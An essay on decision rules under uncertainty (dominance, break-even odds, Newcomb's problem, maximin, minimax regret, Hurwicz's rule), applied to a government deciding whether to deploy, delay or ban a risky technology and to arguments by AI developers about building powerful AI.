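Go does best against Delay when Workable has zero probability, and even then it can't win if the probability of Easy is below 57%. If Easy is above 84%, Go always beats Delay. Between the two figures, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is split between Workable and Hard. A similar calculation shows that Ban can beat Delay only if Hard is above two thirds. Anyone who goes by expected value and gives Easy less than 57% and Hard less than two thirds should therefore choose Delay, and doesn't need more precise estimates.

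This makes disagreements between advisers much easier to handle. An adviser who puts the probability of Easy at 20% and one who puts it at 50% have very different views of the technology, but both figures are below the threshold. Paul Christiano's two figures for the danger from AI imply probabilities of 50% and 85% for Easy, one below the range from 57% to 84% and the other above it. A government unsure which to use has good reason to work on estimating the probability of Easy.

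The thresholds are only as reliable as the payoffs. Suppose the government counted only people alive today, and so cut Delay's scores to 50 in Easy and 45 in Workable. With Hard ruled out, the probability of Easy needed to justify Go would fall from 84% to 47%. People who seem to disagree about the odds may actually disagree about whose welfare to count.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Break-even tests compare expected values, so they assume a neutral attitude to risk. Economists have a measure of near-dominance that allows for a range of attitudes to risk. Almost everyone would give up a sure two dollars for a gamble with a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of one dollar. But the gamble does not stochastically dominate the sure two dollars, because it has only a 99% chance of paying at least two dollars.

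Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, use nearly the same example, with the lowest payoffs reduced by one dollar. They note that someone could rationally refuse such a gamble if money above the sure amount were worth nothing to them. They therefore set aside people with such extreme preferences and ask what everyone else would choose. They call the resulting rule *almost stochastic dominance*.

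To apply it, the analyst draws a curve for each option showing the probability of getting a given sum or less. A lower curve is better. Between one and two dollars, the gamble's curve is higher by 0.01, so the area against it is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. From two dollars to a million, the gamble's curve is lower by 0.99, so the area in its favour is 0.99 × 999,998, or about 990,000. The measure is the area against the gamble divided by the total area between the curves.

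0.01 / (0.01 + 990,000) ≈ 0.00000001

The gamble thus violates stochastic dominance by a ratio of about one in a hundred million. *Almost Dominance* (2023) explains that ordinary stochastic dominance is the special case in which this ratio is zero. The analyst chooses a limit ε, always below one half, and the gamble almost dominates if its ratio is at or below ε. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) uses the term "minimum violation ratio" for the smallest limit an option can meet.

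People may value an extra dollar more at some levels of wealth than at others. Leshno and Levy prove that an option meets the limit ε exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's for everyone whose highest value for an extra dollar is at most 1/ε − 1 times their lowest. With ε at 0.01, that means everyone whose highest value is at most 99 times their lowest. As ε approaches one half, only people who value every dollar equally remain, and the rule becomes a comparison of expected values.

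With equal probabilities, Delay's violation ratio is about 13% against Go and 19% against Ban, both far larger than the ratio for the million-dollar gamble. Delay is the better choice for people with fairly moderate attitudes to risk, but someone who values each point between 20 and 40 more than about four times as much as each point above 40 could reasonably prefer Ban.

Leshno and Levy accept that the choice of ε is subjective. They suggest finding it by experiment, for example by raising a gamble's top prize until 95% of subjects choose the gamble and then calculating the ratio. They proposed a second rule for people who dislike risk, but *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gave a counterexample to the theorem behind it and replaced the definition.

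A more basic difficulty is that the area ratio depends on the scale used to score the payoffs. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) notes that ordinary stochastic dominance, by contrast, holds under any rescaling that keeps the payoffs in the same order. If the million-dollar gamble is scored by the logarithm of the money, so that each tenfold increase counts equally, its ratio rises to about 0.0005, roughly fifty thousand times as high. Economists often use logarithms to describe how people value money, yet Leshno and Levy's rule excludes this preference as extreme when payoffs can fall to zero. The people it excludes are often those most worried about the worst outcomes.

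### Counting scenarios and measuring losses

An option is nearly dominant if it scores close to the best option in every scenario, even if it is rarely the best itself. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely scenarios. A fast programme scores 90.5 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, while a steady programme scores 90 in all of them. The steady programme is nearly dominant because it is never more than half a point behind. The fast programme is not, even though it scores higher in 99 scenarios, because it is 90 points behind in the last.

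The fast programme also does worse on the other measures. Its expected value is about 89.6, slightly below the other programme's 90, and its violation ratio is about 65%, well above the limit of one half. It has the higher expected value only if the probability of the ruinous scenario is below about 0.55%, or 1 in 181. Counting wins leaves out all of this, and the count depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios into columns. If the analyst merged the 99 similar scenarios into one, each programme would win once.

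Manski similarly criticises medical researchers for using the same error limits regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. They conventionally design clinical trials to limit the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5%, but accept a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one. Manski and Tetenov argue that a doctor should be less willing to accept a given chance of error when the difference between the treatments is larger.

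Measuring losses works only if the scale reflects how bad they are. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of making everyone a hundred times richer and a 1% chance of killing them all. If outcomes are measured by income, with today's income as 1 and extinction as 0, adopting the technology almost dominates doing without it, with a violation ratio of about 0.01%. But many people would refuse this gamble, and it would be odd to call them extreme. Someone who would accept at most a 0.1% chance of extinction for those riches should score the present world at 99.9, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the riches are 100. On that scale, the technology's violation ratio is about 91%, and doing without it comes close to dominating.

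## When the choice changes the odds of the scenarios

A dominance argument assumes that each scenario is just as likely whichever option the decision-maker picks. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the example of nuclear disarmament to show how badly the argument can go wrong when this assumption is false.

A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and knows that its rival will follow its lead. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example these payoffs:

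| Option | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War is worse if both sides have nuclear weapons, and even in peace they can cause accidents. Disarming scores 50 points more in both columns, so it dominates.

Someone who believes in deterrence can accept all four numbers and still want the nation to arm, because they think nuclear weapons make war less likely. In Titelbaum's version, this person puts the chance of war at 10% if the nation arms and 80% if it disarms.

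EV(Arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

EV(Disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

Arming is worse in war and worse in peace, but it has the higher expected value because it makes peace much more likely.

The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis that the dominant act is better if one adds the premise that the probabilities "are the same, no matter which act is performed". He did not conclude that nations should arm. A supporter of disarmament could defend the premise by arguing that deterrence prevents some deliberate wars but arming causes about as many accidental ones. They could also concede that arming makes war somewhat less likely. If the chance of war is 10% after arming, disarming still has the higher expected value as long as the chance of war after disarming is below 60%. The dispute is about how much the weapons change the chance of war, which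 the payoffs don't show.

The same mistake is easier to spot in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it, so they shouldn't study. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student values passing at 1 with study and 5 without, and failing at −8 with study and −2 without. Not studying is better whether the student passes or fails. But the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, so the expected value is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Titelbaum finds a similar argument in Shakespeare. Before Agincourt, Henry V tells Westmoreland not to wish for more men, because if they are going to die there are enough of them already, and if they are going to live, fewer men will each have more honour. He leaves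 out that more men would improve their chances of living.

### A dominant option with a lower expected value

Suppose a government is choosing whether to deploy a new technology or hold it back, and an adviser draws up this table:

| Option | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 100 |
| Hold | 0 | 60 |

A catastrophe is possible even if the government holds, for example because another country deploys. Deploy scores 10 in the catastrophe column because the country gets some benefits before it happens. Deploy dominates Hold, so the adviser recommends deploying.

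But deploying might cause the catastrophe. If the chance of one is 50% after Deploy and 5% after Hold, the expected values are

EV(Deploy) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

EV(Hold) = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 60 = 57

Hold is slightly better. If the chance of catastrophe after Deploy were only 40%, Deploy would be worth 64 and would be the better choice. The break-even point is about 48%. So the adviser's argument is invalid even when its conclusion is right, and the government has to estimate how much deployment changes the odds.

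The problem remains even if we don't use probabilities. Maximin also chooses Deploy, because its worst payoff in this table is higher (10 against 0), and so does minimax regret, because Deploy has no regret in either column.

### Repairing the table

Jeffrey's own solution was to keep the columns and give each row its own probabilities. He replaced the probability of a scenario, p(s), with its probability given the option, p(s | c):

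EV(c) = the sum over all scenarios of p(s | c) × w(c, s)

The calculations above use this formula, which gives sensible answers but leaves the misleading table unchanged. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to use dominance or another rule that doesn't use probabilities. The other solution is to change the table's columns. Savage's theory requires scenarios that are independent of the options, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes that the theory gives the right answers if the scenarios are outside the causal influence of the acts.

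For Deploy and Hold, the analyst can get such scenarios by asking what each option would lead to.

| Option | Catastrophe either way | Catastrophe only if the government deploys | Catastrophe only if it holds | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Hold now beats Deploy by 60 to 10 in the second column, so Deploy no longer dominates. The third column would apply if, for example, the technology were the only way to stop a coming pandemic. The same probabilities now apply to both rows. If the four columns have probabilities of 5%, 45%, 0% and 50%, Deploy is worth 55 and Hold 57, as before.

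David Lewis called columns like these *dependency hypotheses*. Each describes whether and how the things the decision-maker cares about depend on what they do. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reports two conditions that Allan Gibbard set for a sound table. The decision-maker must be certain what each option would bring about, in the respects they care about, in each scenario, and certain that the scenario would be the same whatever they did. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the version by Gibbard and William Harper, in which a scenario is causally independent of the choice between A and B if it would hold after A exactly when it would hold after B. "Catastrophe" fails this test if deploying would cause one and holding would not. "Catastrophe only if the government deploys" passes, because it can be true even if the government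 holds and nothing bad happens.

This method has two drawbacks. First, the table grows quickly, since a yes-or-no question about catastrophe needs four columns for two options, eight for three and sixteen for four. Second, there may be no fact about what an option would have led to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Deploying a technology could be similar if the result depends partly on chance.

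Skyrms found a way to avoid this problem that also keeps the table small. The columns list only facts the decision-maker can't influence, and the analyst works out the chances of each outcome within each column. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Deploying it has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is fragile and a 10% chance if it is robust, while holding leaves a 5% chance in both cases.

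| Option | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 |
| Hold | 57 | 57 |

The averages are still 55 and 57, and neither option dominates. These columns are more useful than the earlier four, because engineers can study whether a technology is fragile.

The running table, with its columns Easy, Workable and Hard, is already built this way. How hard the technology is to make safe does not depend on whether the government deploys it, delays it or bans it. This affects how to use expert estimates such as Paul Christiano's even odds of an AI takeover, which assumed rapid development. In a table with a "takeover" column, that figure would belong only in the row for rapid deployment. In the running table, it can serve as the probability that the technology is not Easy, which is the same in every row.

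### Newcomb's problem

An option can be linked to a scenario without influencing it. Seeing someone buy an umbrella is evidence of rain, for example, but the purchase doesn't cause rain. Philosophers disagree about whether such links should count in a decision, and they usually debate this using a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A player faces a closed box and a transparent box containing £1,000. They can take only the closed box or both. The night before, a very reliable predictor scanned the player's brain. If it predicted the player would take only the closed box, it put £1,000,000 inside. If it predicted they would take both, it left the closed box empty.

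| Option | £1,000,000 in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Taking both boxes is £1,000 better in each column. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act would bring about, and nothing the player does now can change what is in the box, so it recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory*, which uses Jeffrey's formula, recommends taking one. For a predictor that is right 95% of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a value of £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both.

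Evidential theorists favor taking one box because the player wants money, and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Their theory also doesn't rely on the notion of a cause, which is notoriously hard to define.

Causal theorists reply that the people who took one box are rich because the predictor put money in their closed box. People who fly business class are also richer than average, but buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Causal theorists also ask the player to imagine a friend who can see inside the closed box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the closed one is empty or full. It seems strange to reject advice that the player knows any well-informed friend would give.

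Philosophers remain divided. Titelbaum cites a 2009 survey of more than three thousand philosophers in which 31% favoured taking two boxes, 21% favoured one, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the figures were 39% and 31%. Jeffrey thought that taking both boxes was right and revised his theory to allow for it. He later gave up the revision and concluded that Newcomb problems "are not decision problems", because the player's brain has already settled what they will do.

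Less fanciful cases have the same structure. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking was harmless and that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. Someone who believed this would expect no health benefit from quitting, yet evidential theory seems to imply that they should quit, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene. Defenders of the theory can answer that a smoker's desire to smoke is already evidence of the gene, and that lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence.

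### Testing the columns

For each column of the payoff table, an analyst can ask whether the choice could help cause that scenario or be evidence for it. If neither is true, causal and evidential decision theorists both accept a dominance argument. If the choice could help cause the scenario, both reject it. They disagree only when the choice is evidence for the scenario but doesn't influence it. Joyce (2009) notes that acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they cause them, so it often doesn't matter whether the analyst requires causal or evidential independence.

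Columns such as "the public trusts the technology" or "regulators are ready in time" usually fail the test, because early deployment could affect both. A column such as "the underlying design has an undiscovered flaw" passes, as long as the flaw is there whatever the government does.

The evidential half of the question matters most when other people reason the same way as the decision-maker. Suppose two prisoners cannot communicate. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But if one of them is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice, Jeffrey's formula gives an expected sentence of 4 years for confessing and 2.4 years for staying silent, so evidential theory recommends silence. Causal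 theory still recommends confessing. Two governments that rely on the same arguments may face a milder version of this problem when each decides whether to deploy. An analyst who suspects this should calculate both ways and tell the government if the ranking changes.

### "It will be built anyway"

Some AI developers justify their work by saying that powerful AI will arrive whatever they do. Sam Altman made an early version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

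Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, contains a similar argument. Anthropic develops AI despite believing that it might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. The company calls this a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others.

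The columns "powerful AI arrives" and "powerful AI does not arrive" fail the test because another company working on powerful AI could make its arrival more likely. A careless argument that used them would make building look close to dominant, since the world is better off with a careful company among the leaders if powerful AI arrives, and the company loses only some money if it doesn't.

Anthropic's wording avoids this mistake, because "coming regardless" describes a scenario that the company's choice can't affect, like the columns in the repaired table. But the argument then covers only that scenario. In at least one other, powerful AI arrives only if Anthropic helps to build it.

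Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome by 2 points out of 100 if powerful AI is coming regardless, but makes it 30 points worse by bringing about a dangerous technology that would otherwise not have existed. If these are the only two scenarios, building has the higher expected value only if the probability of the first is above 30/32, or about 94%. On these numbers, even someone who is 90% sure that powerful AI is coming regardless would have a reason to abstain.

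The best reply is that a single company has very little effect on whether powerful AI arrives. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports this as Anthropic's unconditional belief that such systems are coming whether or not any one company builds them. If one developer withdrew, its staff and investors could move to its competitors. If there is a 1% chance that the company's participation is decisive, building gains about 2 points on average and loses 0.3, so it is clearly the better choice.

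This reply is strong on whether powerful AI arrives, but weaker on when. Another company at the frontier may intensify competition and bring powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work. That harm would also occur in the "coming regardless" scenario, so the 2-point gain must be net of it. If the company does more harm by speeding up AI than good by being careful, abstaining is better even if powerful AI is certain to come.

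A company with too little influence to affect whether AI arrives may also have too little to make it safer. Anthropic's supporters could answer that a leading developer can set an example on safety or influence regulation, even if the technology would have arrived without it. This is plausible for one of a few leading companies, but much less so for the fiftieth entrant.

The reply is also weaker for a group of companies than for any one of them. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. By 2026 OpenAI was at the frontier as well, so a newer company could point to both as evidence that powerful AI was coming anyway. Each company may be right that its own effect on the odds is small, even if together they have made powerful AI much more likely.

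## Choosing among the remaining options without probabilities

The dominance test left the government with all three options, and break-even probabilities help only if its advisers can say something about the odds. If they can't, the government can use a rule that works from the payoffs alone. The four standard rules give these results on the running table:

| Rule | What it compares | Go | Delay | Ban | Choice |
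|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst payoff | 0 | 20 | 40 | Ban |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 80 | 20 | 60 | Delay |
| Equal probabilities | Average payoff | 33.3 | 61.7 | 40 | Delay |
| Hurwicz | Mix of best and worst payoff | 100α | 20 + 65α | 40 | Depends on α |

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the government chooses. Each rule has a sensible rationale, but with a small change to the table, any of them can lead to an odd choice.

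### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. As a formula, the rule is:

choose c to maximise [the minimum over s of w(c, s)]

Ban wins because it has the highest guaranteed payoff. Choosing by guaranteed payoff makes good sense in a game against an opponent who will exploit any weakness, but the difficulty of making a technology safe does not increase because the government has chosen Delay.

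Maximin compares options only by their worst scores. It would still pick Ban if Delay scored 39 in Hard instead of 20, even though Delay would then be only one point worse than Ban in Hard, 45 points better in Easy and 40 points better in Workable. Maximin also ranks Go equal to an option that scores 0 in every column. Dominitz and Manski note that Savage criticised this pessimism in his 1951 review of Wald's book.

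The best-known dispute about maximin concerns justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. He argued that they would use maximin and so protect the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street. He also gave the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job involves a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

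Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices, though. He thought it suited situations in which people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The example does not meet these conditions, because the New Yorker has good statistics on air crashes and cares a lot about getting the better job.

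### The precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to define the precautionary principle more exactly. This is roughly the idea that a society should act against a serious threat before scientists know how likely it is. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger versions, governments should forbid an activity unless somebody can show that it is safe. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that these versions forbid everything, because a ban has dangers of its own.

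Gardiner's narrower version applies maximin only when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threats considered are realistic. This deals with the street-crossing objection and limits Sunstein's, since people can dismiss far-fetched dangers on both sides. But it leaves a lot to judgement. Ban's average includes the pandemic that the technology would have stopped. If the analyst gave that pandemic its own column, with 0 for Ban and 10 for Delay, maximin would pick Delay. So the advice depends on whether the pandemic counts as a realistic threat.

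The running table does not clearly meet Gardiner's conditions either. Go could lead to a catastrophe people could hardly accept, which is a reason to reject it. But Ban's only advantage over Delay is scoring 40 rather than 20 in Hard, and choosing Ban means giving up a possible 80 or 85. On a scale built from gambles, the step from 40 to 80 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 40, so a government that filled in these numbers cares about gains above the guaranteed amount.

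If "catastrophe" meant extinction, the government might rescore Ban at 99, meaning that it would care very little about further gains. Go would then have a higher expected value than Ban only for someone at least 99% sure of Easy. Harsanyi's supporters can say that good scoring already produces the caution that maximin was supposed to add. I think this is mostly right, but people may be sure they don't want to gamble with extinction and still be unable to say whether they would accept a 1% chance of it or a 0.01% chance.

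### Minimax regret

Savage's review of Wald suggested a different way to do fairly well in every scenario. It replaces payoffs with regrets and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

regret(c, s) = [the maximum over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s)

choose c to minimise [the maximum over s of regret(c, s)]

In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) describes an option's largest regret as its maximum distance from optimality. The rule therefore picks the option with the smallest maximum distance, which here is Delay.

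Minimax regret counts only the losses that a better choice could have prevented. Suppose the analyst adds a column for a disaster unrelated to the technology, in which every option scores 0. Maximin then ranks all the options equally, but each has zero regret in the new column, so Delay is still the best option under minimax regret.

However, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an official proposes Fortress, a plan to spend everything on defences that are very effective if the technology can't be made safe and worthless otherwise. It scores 0, 0 and 100. Since the best payoff in Hard is now 100 instead of 40, the regrets become:

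| Option | Easy | Workable | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Delay | 15 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Ban | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Fortress | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret now picks Ban. The government has rejected Fortress, but hearing about it has made the government switch from Delay to Ban.

Decision theorists criticize the rule for violating the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces this criticism back to Savage's time and finds that such failures are very common. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered them a serious objection to the rule. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that a reasonable person's choice can depend on which options are available, because the options themselves carry information. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea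 but decline it if the acquaintance also offered cocaine.

Sen's point is sound in general but does not help much here. Fortress shows that the government could achieve far more in Hard than it thought. But neither Delay nor Ban achieves that better result, and Ban is still only 20 points better than Delay in Hard, so it is hard to see why learning about Fortress should favour Ban over Delay.

An analyst can limit this problem by first listing the best achievable option for each scenario. Later proposals then cannot reorder the options already on the list, because adding an option that is never strictly best in any scenario leaves the regret of the others unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds its version of minimax regret on a weaker condition that covers only such additions. Fortress falls outside the condition because it is strictly best in Hard.

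### Equal probabilities

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774 that people who have no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, or the principle of insufficient reason. Applied to a table with n columns, it tells the government to pick the option with the highest average payoff:

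choose c to maximise (1/n) × [the sum over s of w(c, s)]

The rule again selects Delay and, unlike maximin, uses every payoff. It also respects dominance and is unaffected by options like Fortress. Strictly speaking, it does use probabilities, but they come from the layout of the table rather than from evidence.

That is also its weakness, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities into columns. Suppose five engineers each describe a different reason why the technology might stay unsafe, and the analyst replaces Hard with five columns, each with Hard's payoffs, for a total of seven. Delay now averages (85 + 80 + 5 × 20)/7, or about 38, so Ban wins with 40. The probability that the technology is unsafe throughout has risen from one third to five sevenths, although nobody has learned anything about it. Someone who preferred to deploy could instead split Easy into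 seven columns, and Go would then beat Delay by about 77.8 to 77.2.

The government could fix this by assuming that the five new columns together are only as likely as Easy, but that assumption is a judgement about probability. The government turned to the rule because its advisers could not agree on such a judgement.

### Hurwicz's rule

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, introduced his rule in a short discussion paper in February 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post on its history, explains that he wanted a rule for people whose evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. It gives each option a score between its best and worst payoffs:

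H(c) = α × (best payoff of c) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of c)

This is maximin when α is 0, and when α is 1 the government considers only the best case. Delay's score is 85α + 20(1 − α), or 20 + 65α, which exceeds Ban's 40 when α is above 20/65, or about 0.31. Go's score is 100α, which exceeds Delay's when α is above 20/35, or about 0.57. So under this rule a pessimistic government chooses Ban, a moderate one chooses Delay and an optimistic one chooses Go.

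A government can find its α by asking what guaranteed payoff would be exactly as good as Go. Go's score is 100α, so a government that considers a guaranteed 45 exactly as good as Go has an α of 0.45 and should choose Delay. But two ministers may give different answers, and the rule provides no way to choose between them. Their disagreement is then about optimism rather than the odds, and it may be even harder to settle with evidence.

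Hurwicz's rule also ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. Suppose ten years of safety work were useless, so that Delay scored 20 in Workable instead of 80. Its best payoff would still be 85 and its worst 20, so its Hurwicz score would not change. At an α of 0.45 the rule would still pick Delay, although Ban would now be better in two of the three scenarios.

### Why no rule avoids every defect

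The mathematician John Milnor showed that these defects are not just oversights that a cleverer rule could fix. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that he published as a book chapter in 1954, compared the rules by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and checking which ones each rule satisfies. Three of the conditions separate the four rules:

| Rule | Added options don't reorder the others | Duplicate columns make no difference | A shared bonus makes no difference |
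|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal probabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | No |

A shared bonus is an amount that every option gains in one scenario. Suppose an ally promises compensation worth 60 points in Hard, whatever the government has done. This should not affect the choice, because the differences between the options stay the same. But it raises Delay's payoff in Hard from 20 to 80 and Ban's from 40 to 100. Delay's worst payoff is now 80, while Ban's is still 40 because Ban also gets 40 in another scenario, so maximin switches from Ban to Delay.

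Milnor proved that no rule can meet some very basic requirements and also be unaffected by added options, duplicate columns, and bonuses shared by every option in a scenario. The basic requirements are that the rule ranks the options consistently, treats the columns alike, and prefers an option that is better in every scenario. Assigning equal probabilities is the only rule that meets these requirements and is unaffected by added options and shared bonuses, but duplicating a column can change its result.

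Someone might escape by denying that shared bonuses should make no difference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, blocks this route with a proof that uses ordinary dominance instead. It needs only three options, shown here with payoffs of 0 and 100:

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
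| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Scenarios 2 and 3 are duplicates for options A and B, so the analyst can merge them. A then yields 100 and 0, and B yields 0 and 100. There is no reason to think either column more likely, so A and B are equally good. Swapping scenarios 1 and 3 turns B into C, so B and C are equally good too. It follows that A and C are equally good. But C matches A in two scenarios and beats it by 100 in the other, so C must be better.

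Economists and philosophers have drawn different lessons from this kind of argument. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow used similar conditions, with a weaker version of dominance that allows A and C to tie, and proved that anyone who accepts them can consider only the best and worst payoffs. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule and finds the reasons for rejecting both minimax regret and equal probabilities convincing. The blog post on Hurwicz treats the same result as a warning that conditions which look harmless can cause problems when combined, and its author now thinks that considering only the extremes is too restrictive. The blog post's reading seems better, because C is plainly better than A and there must be something wrong with a set of conditions that makes them tie.

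Gustafsson concludes that if every plausible rule is sensitive to how the analyst divides the columns, that sensitivity can't be a special reason to reject equal probabilities, though it is the usual objection to them. He suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of columns. A reader commenting on the blog post explains the difficulty by saying that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to decide how much the middle cases should count.

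A decision-maker can still choose the rule whose defect would do the least harm in their case. Minimax regret is safer when the list of options is complete but the columns could be drawn in many ways, while assigning equal probabilities is safer when the columns follow a natural division but new options keep arriving. A government facing a transformative technology usually has neither a complete list of options nor a natural way to divide the columns, so it should try several rules and see whether they agree. In the running table, minimax regret, equal probabilities and Hurwicz's rule with mid-range weights all favour Delay.

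### Manski's case for minimax regret

Some economists defend minimax regret with its own list of conditions. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* reports that Jörg Stoye found eight, and that any rule meeting all of them must be minimax regret. Manski prefers to judge rules by their consequences for the people affected. He argues that a planner without credible probabilities should want a choice that can't be far from the best one in any scenario.

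He also likes how the rule balances two kinds of error when a planner can divide a population between treatments. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 20% and 90%. Giving everyone the new treatment could lose 30 percentage points, and giving everyone the old one could miss out on 40. Maximin gives everyone the old treatment. With U and L for the highest and lowest possible cure rates, minimax regret gives the new treatment to this share of patients:

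(U_new − L_old) / [(U_new − L_old) + (U_old − L_new)] = 40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%

The loss is then at most about 17 points, whichever way the uncertainty turns out. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. This approach works in medicine when one patient's treatment does not affect other patients, but it would not work for a technology whose failure in one region could spread everywhere.

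A more serious objection is that minimax regret ignores what people do know about the odds. If every adviser thought Hard was at least 90% likely, Ban would have a much higher expected value than Delay, but minimax regret would still pick Delay. Manski's argument therefore applies best when nobody can defend even a rough estimate. (Other rules use sets of probabilities to take account of partial agreement.)

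### Dividing an AI developer's computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a regulator who must divide an AI developer's computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, an advance that takes 18 months at full speed.

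The options are fixed splits in steps of half a percentage point. The regulator can consider only splits that reduce customers' services during the period by at most 11.5% and delay no milestone by more than a year. The scenarios are 13 "technologies", or ways that safety research might work. For example, it might be more or less productive, or its results might not carry over to stronger models. In some scenarios it also speeds up capabilities, and in others the danger continues after the period ends. Gan measures regret as the extra probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, compared with the best split the regulator could have chosen if it had known which technology applied.

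At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety 5% and customers 45%. If customers can use all the computing power that research frees up at the end, minimax regret raises the safety share to 14.5% and takes all of the increase from customers. Four of the 13 scenarios show what this achieves:

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe with the chosen split | Regret (points) |
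|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Also speeds up capabilities | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an assumption, not an estimate. The pattern of regret is more informative than the levels. In all ten scenarios where safety research does not speed up capabilities, the chosen split has zero regret to two decimal places. The regulator would choose about the same split whether or not safety research was productive, so not knowing adds almost no regret. The largest regret, 5.90 points, comes from a scenario where safety work does speed up capabilities. Safety work then means giving up fewer services, so a regulator who knew this would choose more of it. Finding out in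 advance whether safety work speeds up capabilities would cut the largest regret to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90.

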